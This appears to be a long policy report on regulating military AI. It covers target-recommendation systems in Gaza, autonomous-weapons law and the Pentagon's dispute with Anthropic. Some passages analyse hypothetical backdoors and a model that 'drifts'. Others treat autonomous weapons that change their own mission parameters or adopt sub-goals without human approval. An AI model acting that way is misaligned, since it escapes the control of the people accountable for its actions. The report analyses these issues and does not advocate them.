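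Outside audit would be the better safeguard if enough competent auditors existed, and it's unclear that they do. An early version of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the then-new auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Illinois allows until 2028, and the White House Accord gave its signatories about three months. A firm hired this December could confirm that a company has a safety team and keeps the records it promised. But to judge whether the company's tests would reveal a model that tampers with logs, the firm would need people who can run such tests themselves, and many of them work for the companies it would be auditing.

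## Military exemptions and AI that recommends targets

When an army buys a frontier model, the developer still has to assess catastrophic or systemic risks and report incidents. But neither the AI Act nor the American state laws regulate how the army uses the model.

### Where European law stops

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, applies the exclusion to private contractors as well as ministries. A further sentence, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 2*, also excludes systems not placed on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. An example would be software in the United States that produces a target list for a military base in Germany.

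The legislators' reasons, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, were that defence policy is mainly a matter for the member states and that public international law is the more suitable framework for military AI.

The same recital covers dual use, mostly according to how a system is used. A company that sells a product for both civilian and military purposes must make it comply with the Act, but the Act does not cover the army's own use. If a police force uses a system built for the army, even temporarily, the Act applies and the police must ensure the system complies. If an army uses a civilian product in war, the Act does not cover that use.

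The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence. Its exemption for national security is narrower, since states need not apply the convention there but must still respect international law, including their human rights obligations.

### One model, three customers

Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model to build software that reads reports and images and ranks cases by urgency. The company sells the software to a hospital, a police force and an army.

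| Customer | What the software ranks | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Emergency patients waiting for a doctor | High-risk; may also be a medical device |
| Police force | People at risk of domestic violence | High-risk; registered in a non-public part of the EU database |
| Army | Buildings to attack | Outside the Act |

From December 2027, the company will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on accuracy, for the hospital and the police but not for the army. It might therefore never test whether the software mistakes a clinic for a command post, even if it tests thoroughly whether the software overlooks a patient with a stroke.

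The military exemption only partly covers the underlying model. Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not models, so the developer keeps its duties for a general-purpose model as long as it also offers that model to civilian customers in the EU. Those duties concern the model's general risks and would not give the AI Office authority over the army's list of buildings.

A system can also move outside the Act's scope without being sold. Suppose the police use the software to rank suspects in a bomb plot, then pass their copy to the domestic intelligence service, which ranks the same people. The first use is law enforcement and the second is probably national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, and that the Act does too little to resolve the uncertainty. A government that wanted to avoid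 the high-risk rules would have a reason to have the intelligence service do the ranking.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

International law requires some checks before an army uses a new system. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a drone that recognises tanks, military lawyers would want to know how often it confuses a tank with a tractor, and whether a commander can confine it to an area without tractors.

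Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. Only a minority of states are known to carry out these reviews systematically. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires the reviews, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

It is disputed whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. A database is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but "means or method of warfare" is a broader phrase, and an army that bombs whichever targets the software ranks highest has arguably adopted a new method. The broader reading seems better because an Article 36 review is meant to find unlawful effects before they occur, and a faulty target list can cause as many of them as a faulty missile. A state that prefers the narrower reading can skip the review, possibly without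 anyone finding out.

### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue update

The most detailed national policy is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system in the familiar way, as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that phrase does not require a person to approve each strike.

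Three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

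The directive also requires a weapon to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. This rule is stricter in one respect than the AI Act's test for substantial modification, because it makes no exception for changes the manufacturer planned. "Operating state" might cover an agent whose memory has changed while its weights have not.

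On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

Commentators disagree about how much the update should change. Just Security, an online law journal, recommends keeping the directive's structure and tightening its definitions, because officials and critics routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further, arguing that people apply the definition to drones and munitions but overlook the software that assigns targets to them. It recommends that the directive cover any agent that can select and engage targets without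 further human intervention, whether the agent is in a missile or on a server.

The proposal would close a gap for software that launches strikes by itself, but it would do less for software that sends its choices to an officer. Its effect would depend largely on the meaning of "capable" in the proposed definition. If the word covers a system that has an approval button but could work without it, the directive could apply to software that an army has so far used only for advice.

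### Declarations, summits and nuclear weapons

Several international commitments cover military AI in general, including decision-support systems. None of them is legally binding.

The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Endorsing states agree to hold legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures are sensible for a targeting system, but no institution could rule that an endorsing state had broken its commitments if it gave its officers ten seconds to check each target.

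The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). At the Seoul summit in September 2024, 61 countries supported a "blueprint for action". At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not. Support at the United Nations is wider, perhaps because the General Assembly's resolution on military AI requires less. The Assembly adopted it by 159 votes to 2 in December 2024, affirming that international law applies throughout a system's life cycle and asking states for their views.

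Commitments on nuclear weapons are narrower and clearer. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The American position has become less clear, however. Guidance issued under Biden forbade agencies to remove the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, but NSPM-11 rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which apparently includes that ban. The public rule is now weaker, but the practice may well be unchanged, since Congress has separately stated a policy of requiring human action to carry out such decisions, and the new memorandum has a classified annex.

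### From data to strike

Suppose an army is fighting in a city with 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are enemy fighters. Its decision-support system collects phone records, drone video, intercepted messages and the names of known fighters. Engineers train it on people analysts have already identified as fighters. If analysts counted some municipal workers among them, the software will flag people who behave like municipal workers.

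The software then gives every adult a score, and everyone above a threshold becomes a candidate target. Assume it flags 90% of the fighters and only 2% of the civilians. That sounds accurate, but there are 49 times as many civilians as fighters:

- 90% of 2,000 fighters is 1,800 people.
- 2% of 98,000 civilians is 1,960 people.

More than half of the 3,760 candidates are therefore civilians. The army could change whom it considers attacking by editing the threshold in a settings file. A higher threshold would produce a shorter list with a smaller share of civilians, and a lower one would add candidates when commanders run out of targets.

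Next, the software ranks the candidates, perhaps by seniority, confidence and how easily aircraft can reach them. An officer sees a name, a score and a short summary. One officer who spends 20 seconds on each candidate can approve the whole list in about 21 hours. Checking each candidate for 30 minutes would take 1,880 hours, or 235 eight-hour shifts.

In the last step, the strike, someone matches the approved name to a location and chooses a weapon. Errors can occur here even if the officer was right about the person. The target's phone may now belong to a cousin, or a second family may have moved into the building since the drone last passed.

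Rules on autonomous weapons do not cover AI that recommends targets for an officer to approve, because the officer intervenes before the attack. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The characterisation of autonomous weapons that states have been negotiating in Geneva also excludes systems in which a person intervenes at this stage. Neither text distinguishes between an officer who takes half an hour and one who takes 20 seconds, so an army can make approval almost automatic without bringing the system into the stricter category.

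The law of armed conflict still applies to the attack itself. Those who plan it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and approving a list without reading it would be hard to defend. But this duty applies to each attack and does not set rules for testing the software beforehand. An investigator would also need the army's own logs, because only they can show what the officer saw and for how long.

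### What has emerged about Gaza and Iran

Most of the public evidence on Israel's use of such systems in Gaza comes from journalists' interviews with soldiers. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians at its peak. After staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

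If both figures are right and refer to the same list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers also said that a strike on one junior militant was allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians. People set that limit, and even a perfectly accurate list would not have changed it.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it is lawful. The denial is narrower than it appears, because a tool that cross-references sources to produce names can serve much the same purpose as one that identifies people. The main disagreement is over how carefully analysts checked those names. Six consistent accounts are serious evidence, but nobody outside the army has been able to compare them with its records.

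The military has spoken more openly about the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings as targets. In 2023 its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine had produced 100 in a day, half of which were attacked. Kochavi was proud of this speed, and his figures support the claim about it, but they don't show how many of the targets were wrong.

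Less information is available about Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military has confirmed using AI there and has said that people make the final decisions. The assurance rules out a fully autonomous strike. Judging the quality of the decisions would also require knowing how many recommendations each officer handled, how long they spent on them and what share they rejected. A military could publish rejection rates after a war without revealing much about its methods.

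### Speed, precision and judgement

NSPM-11 presents AI as a way to "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". This is plausible, because software can compare a proposed strike with a list of hospitals and schools, detect children in drone footage that a tired analyst has missed, or suggest a smaller bomb. It can also save officers time that they could spend watching a building before they attack. People make terrible targeting errors without AI, usually when they are rushed or short of information.

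The benefit depends on what the army does with the time it saves. Suppose it carries out 50 strikes a week, killing an average of two civilians per strike, or 100 in total. New software halves the deaths per strike but lets the army carry out 250 strikes a week. Civilian deaths rise to 250 a week, even though officers can truthfully say that strikes have become more precise. A claim about precision should therefore include the number of strikes.

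*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) provides some experimental evidence on how people respond to AI advice about targets. Participants classified briefly shown images as enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They were students and online volunteers, and the researchers deliberately made the images hard to read. Trained officers with better evidence should do better, though the six officers' accounts from Gaza describe even less scrutiny than these volunteers had reason to apply.

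Experience with AI may help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an algorithm. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those who knew most were better at judging when to follow it. The political declaration's call for training is therefore reasonable, though training cannot help an officer who has no time to use it.

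For these reasons, formal approval is a poor measure of human control. An army could instead set a minimum review time, require a second source of intelligence that the software did not use, and suspend the system when officers reject too few recommendations that are known to be false. These measures would slow decisions, and speed is the main reason armies buy such systems, so few armies are likely to adopt them without an outside rule.

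### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Few binding rules govern military use, so some limits have come from the companies that supply the models. The main test of these limits began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) asked Anthropic to drop its limits.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million with those two limits in place.

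The department then insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

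Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk in early March.

The Pentagon had a serious argument for being in charge, because elected governments, unlike software companies, answer for wars. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's negotiators had indicated in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its two lines. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack. Thayer (2026) argues the department's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, citing the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

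The claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model was much weaker. In a four-page memorandum, Michael warned of hidden "backdoors", of a model that might "drift", and of a company that could disable it in the middle of an operation. But no one rebutted the evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Deployed versions of Claude are static, and the department tests each new one before use. An agent built on Claude could still drift through its memory, but that would come from the military's own data, not from anything Anthropic did.

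Other conduct was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The district court in California ruled for the company on 27 August. It found unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, a denial of due process, and a breach of the procurement law behind the first designation. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge did not think that arguing over terms made a supplier an adversary.

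The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), applying a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). At the hearing in May, one of the two had called the model "a fundamental black box", while the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

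The "black box" point is true of Claude, but it is just as true of its competitors, as the government conceded in California. It could justify keeping every large language model out of weapons, but it does not explain why the Pentagon should exclude only one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 statute stands.

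### Contract terms in place of law

A contract can set a limit quickly, and it can cover uses that the AI Act does not. Anthropic's two limits restricted the military more than the law did, which was one of the Pentagon's objections to them. But Anthropic could not see the prompts that the military sent to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. If an officer had used Claude in an autonomous weapon, the company would have learned of it only from the customer, a contractor or the press.

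The limits were also narrow. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not stop an officer from asking Claude to rank buildings as targets and then approving the list. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Even the strictest supplier in this dispute appears to have left decision support almost entirely to the customer.

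The public seldom sees the terms of military AI contracts, so the parties can drop a limit they negotiated without the public knowing. The Intercept had to sue for the records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI's military contracts that Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

NSPM-11, an American national security memorandum, requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many saw this as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

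An "any lawful use" clause sets a reasonable standard where the law is detailed. The most detailed American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote, can waive in part and is now rewriting. When the Pentagon is the customer, it can therefore decide much of what the clause allows it to do.

A final victory for Anthropic would not restore its two restrictions. Even the California judge accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and Hegseth told the company in February that many others had never raised such concerns.

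## International talks on autonomous weapons

A contract term or a national directive limits only one customer or one army. For more than a decade, states have discussed common limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one banning blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

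In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said it met for 30 days over three years, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The group adopted its report by consensus, formally on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch proposed that day to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

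The report binds nobody. But it contains the most detailed text on autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia and China have all accepted.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system in one long sentence. The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines that sentence's wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

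The sentence begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". This covers both a drone that carries its own camera, computer and warhead and a missile launcher that gets its targets from a radar and a server many kilometres away. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that the weapon could not work without them. Those drafts would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data.

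In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase means the same as the old one and avoids a term that delegations understood in different ways. Sari doubts this. Engineers design a launcher to fit its missile, but in a military network, sensors, analysis software and weapons can work together much more loosely and swap roles as circumstances change. It may then be impossible to list the parts of the "weapon" in advance.

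Next, the combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". Shortly before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch said he understood these words to refer to what a system can do, regardless of its design purpose or primary function, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. The Phalanx gun would therefore probably count, because it can fire on a crewed aircraft even though its main role is against missiles.

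Sari points out that, read literally, "capable" could cover individual sensors because they might contribute to an attack. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon. This reading seems too broad, since the sentence concerns what the combination can do, and a radar alone cannot engage anything. Legal review would still be difficult in practice. A network of ten radars, four analysis programs and five launchers has 200 possible combinations of one of each, and an update to one program affects 50 of them. A state would have to review the whole network or decide which combinations its forces may use.

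The system must also be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". In den Bosch recorded that the word "capable" applies to this phrase too. A drone that can kill people therefore counts even if an army uses it only to destroy unattended radars.

The last condition is that the system can do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Merely describing what to attack does not count as intervention. In den Bosch distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that the personnel have identified themselves. If a commander sends a drone after any tank in a valley, the drone chooses which tank to attack, so it is an autonomous weapon. If the commander picks out one column of six tanks and orders an attack on it, the drone apparently falls outside the characterisation for that attack.

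Decision-support systems also seem to fall outside the definition. But the word "capable" might cover software that could attack if its approval step were removed, as it might in the definition that CSIS proposed for Directive 3000.09.

No delegation disputed the chair's understanding when he invited comments, which gives it some weight in later negotiations. But the understanding is not part of the adopted text, and In den Bosch himself called paragraph 25 a working characterisation. The paragraph allows states to agree on something different later.

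### Prohibitions, and what the final week removed

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, set out three prohibitions on use. They covered:

- autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law;
- autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires;
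- attacks on civilians or civilian objects.

The first and third largely apply existing rules to a new kind of weapon. The second also has a basis in existing law, but it is the most useful for systems that learn. A drone with an ordinary, lawful warhead may still be unlawful to use if its operators cannot predict what it will fire at. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

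A fourth provision would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The text therefore concentrates on how armies use these weapons and gives less coverage to the trade in them, which Armenia had wanted the group to address.

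According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, and the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. It attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States, that insisted on changing widely supported provisions. Austria also complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute.

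Deleting reliability and predictability matters most for the second prohibition. A commander must be able to anticipate the effects of an attack, but the text no longer separately requires the weapon to be predictable enough for that. According to In den Bosch's summary, the adopted report includes a softer requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

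### Control, judgement and limits on an attack

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the end of the talks, the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Delegations spent much of the last week on the word order because the order affects whether a person has to supervise a weapon while it operates.

Israel preferred the new order. At another meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate argued that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, might suggest continuous human control. Israel thinks people can also exercise judgment beforehand, through the weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to put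 "human" before both words. Greece also preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that humans exercise control.

Britain reasonably argued that direct human control is only part of what makes an attack lawful. A software boundary that a drone cannot cross may protect a village better than a tired operator watching a screen. But a person still has to set the boundary and determine whether anyone lives inside it.

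Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, citing air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, offered an interpretation that addresses this objection. In its view, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon directly. For example, a naval officer could control a defensive gun's effects by activating it for 20 minutes over an empty stretch of sea, without confirming each shot.

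The December draft said that, to keep a weapon's effects under control, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can carry out by itself. They should also confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects, ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself, and place it under a responsible chain of command. During the final week, the chair's suggestions omitted the limit on the number of attacks, which the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted restored.

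The list in the draft had no figures, so it could not settle before launch whether a mission's limits were strict enough. One commander might send a drone to look for armoured vehicles for two hours in an area of 25 square kilometres, with a maximum of four attacks. Another might send the same model out for 30 days over 10,000 square kilometres, with no maximum. Both have limited the duration and the area, but the second mission would be hard to defend because the commander cannot anticipate where civilians will move over 30 days.

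Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC described them as a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, with details that vary by case. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" risked making essential safeguards optional. Without a common figure or a clear duty, two armies could follow the same list of measures and operate very differently.

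### Weapons that alter their own mission

One measure in the December draft dealt directly with self-modification. It called for states to ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft did not define mission parameters, but they presumably include what a weapon may attack, where and for how long.

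*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers at a meeting in January were concerned about the word "significantly" and about AI that receives continuous updates. By the start of the final session, the draft rule covered target parameters as well as mission parameters, and Human Rights Watch understood it to mean that only a human could change them.

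On 3 September In den Bosch circulated a revision that used "material" instead. He said the group now used this term throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. Turkey's statement the next day refers to mission parameters in connection with paragraph 36(d), so the rule apparently was kept under that number. The adopted version therefore most likely requires human intervention for any material change to the parameters. It is less certain that the text still explicitly mentions real-time machine learning.

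"Material" is hardly more precise than "significantly". It may be slightly stricter, since lawyers often use it for anything, however small, that could affect an outcome. Extending a search area by one kilometre might be material next to a refugee camp but not in a desert. The weapon would have to distinguish the two cases, or its designers would have to block the extension in both places.

Before joining the consensus, Turkey stated for the record that it understands paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". It also maintains that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

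Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack tanks within a 20-by-20-kilometre square for three hours. If an enemy jams its signal and the drone takes another route inside the square, it has changed its plan but not its mission, and nobody would object. But if it finds no tanks and extends its search five kilometres beyond the square, it has changed a parameter of the mission, which it should not do without a person's prior approval.

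In the third, more troublesome case, a truck with an anti-aircraft gun fires at the drone, which adopts the sub-goal of destroying the truck so that it can keep looking for tanks. Under Turkey's reading, the drone may do this if the commander authorised self-protection in advance. A broad enough authorisation would let a weapon attack kinds of targets that nobody had named, without changing any parameter. The distinction discussed earlier between an agent's stated purpose and its sub-goals therefore matters in weapons law too.

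The rule also appears not to cover changes in how a weapon interprets its parameters. If the drone's software learns during the mission that a large vehicle in a field is usually a tank, it may classify tractors as tanks and attack them. Its instructions would still be to attack tanks, inside the same square and for the same three hours.

The December draft addressed this problem with a separate measure, which asked states to review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Like Directive 3000.09, the measure made no exception for planned changes. It would suit updates between missions but would be unworkable during a mission, because a drone that updated itself every ten minutes would need 18 reviews in three hours.

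For such a drone, the prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate is a better safeguard than the rule on mission parameters. A commander who cannot tell what the drone will identify as a tank after its eighteenth update should not launch it. Armies could largely avoid the problem by freezing the software before take-off and waiting until the drone lands to review anything it has learned. They would lose some ability to adapt to new camouflage or decoys during a battle. Because freezing has to be built into the weapon, the deletion of references to design and development is a particular loss here.

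### The ICRC's two additions

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty. It also proposed two rules that would go beyond existing law.

The first would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used so that people trigger them by presence, proximity or contact, as well as those whose target profile represents people. A sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters a zone would be illegal. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are protected from attack, so a machine would have to recognise a raised hand, a white cloth or a man who can no longer hold his rifle. The ICRC also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to acquire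 these weapons if armies develop them.

The second rule would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars, which do not normally switch to civilian use. Other objects are military targets only because of their use, purpose or location, and they can lose that status quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian service. An autonomous weapon that received its target list in the morning might destroy the bus in the afternoon, when it is carrying schoolchildren.

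These rules would still permit most of Singapore's air-defence example, because an incoming missile is military by nature. They would restrict armies more on land. Many forces mount guns on ordinary pick-up trucks, and an autonomous weapon might have to ignore these trucks or wait for a person to select them. The first rule would also prohibit autonomous attacks on infantry but still allow attacks on the vehicles beside them. Armies that plan to use large numbers of small drones against infantry are unlikely to accept that willingly.

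Neither proposal was in the July draft, although earlier versions had contained a restriction similar to the second. Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people but was willing to leave it to later negotiations. The ICRC asked states to adopt the draft with the additions it proposed, but considered the existing version enough to begin treaty talks in 2027.

### Whether existing law is enough

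At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. It also believes autonomous weapons have big advantages for humanitarian law.

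The December draft affirmed that humanitarian law governs all weapons, past, present and future, and it placed legal obligations on states and people, not on machines. If an army's drone unlawfully destroys a hospital, the state is responsible under international law even if nobody can identify the officer or engineer at fault. A well-designed autonomous weapon might also cause less harm than a frightened soldier, because it can risk waiting before it fires.

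The argument that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap concerns whether individuals can be held responsible. Suppose a drone that passed months of tests misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier and kills 20 people. To convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor generally has to prove intent. The commander believed the test results, the engineers did not know about the bus, and no court can try the drone. Panama argued in the final session that states need human control partly to determine who is legally responsible after a violation. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement by an international coalition of campaign groups, similarly ties accountability to meaningful human control.

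But the same gap exists for people. A pilot who honestly mistakes the bus for a troop carrier has usually committed no war crime either, because not every fatal error is a crime under the law of war. If autonomous weapons are judged by the same standard as pilots, the lack of a conviction does not by itself show that the law has failed.

An autonomous drone's mistake is harder to investigate than a pilot's. Investigators can ask a pilot what he saw and why he fired, but the drone's choice may depend on millions of numbers in a model that nobody can fully interpret. That makes it harder to decide whether the commander or the engineers were careless, so deleting traceability and explainability from the September text weakens the claim that existing law is sufficient. The same fault can also occur in every drone that runs the same software, whereas 500 pilots are unlikely to misidentify the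 same kind of bus in the same way.

Specific limits would help with this. Under the ICRC's second rule, an investigator could check the mission settings to see whether the commander had sent the drone after anything other than objects that are military by nature, without inquiring into the commander's intentions. Breaking such a rule would not automatically be a war crime, but a military court or disciplinary board would have a definite rule to enforce.

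States do not all accept the same existing law. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. It stated for the record that "must" in the September text reflects each state's own existing obligations, and that accepting the text does not mean accepting those provisions as customary law. Much of Additional Protocol I binds non-parties as custom, but states can dispute which parts. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

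Russia's position is therefore stronger on the basic principles than on how they apply. Those principles already cover autonomous weapons, but they do not specify how long a commander may leave one unattended or what it may learn during that time.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 supporting states in August 2026, and Human Rights Watch reported 76 in September. Seventy of the 76 were CCW parties, a majority of the CCW's 128 parties. At the United Nations on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject, though it did not commit them to a treaty, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty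 talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

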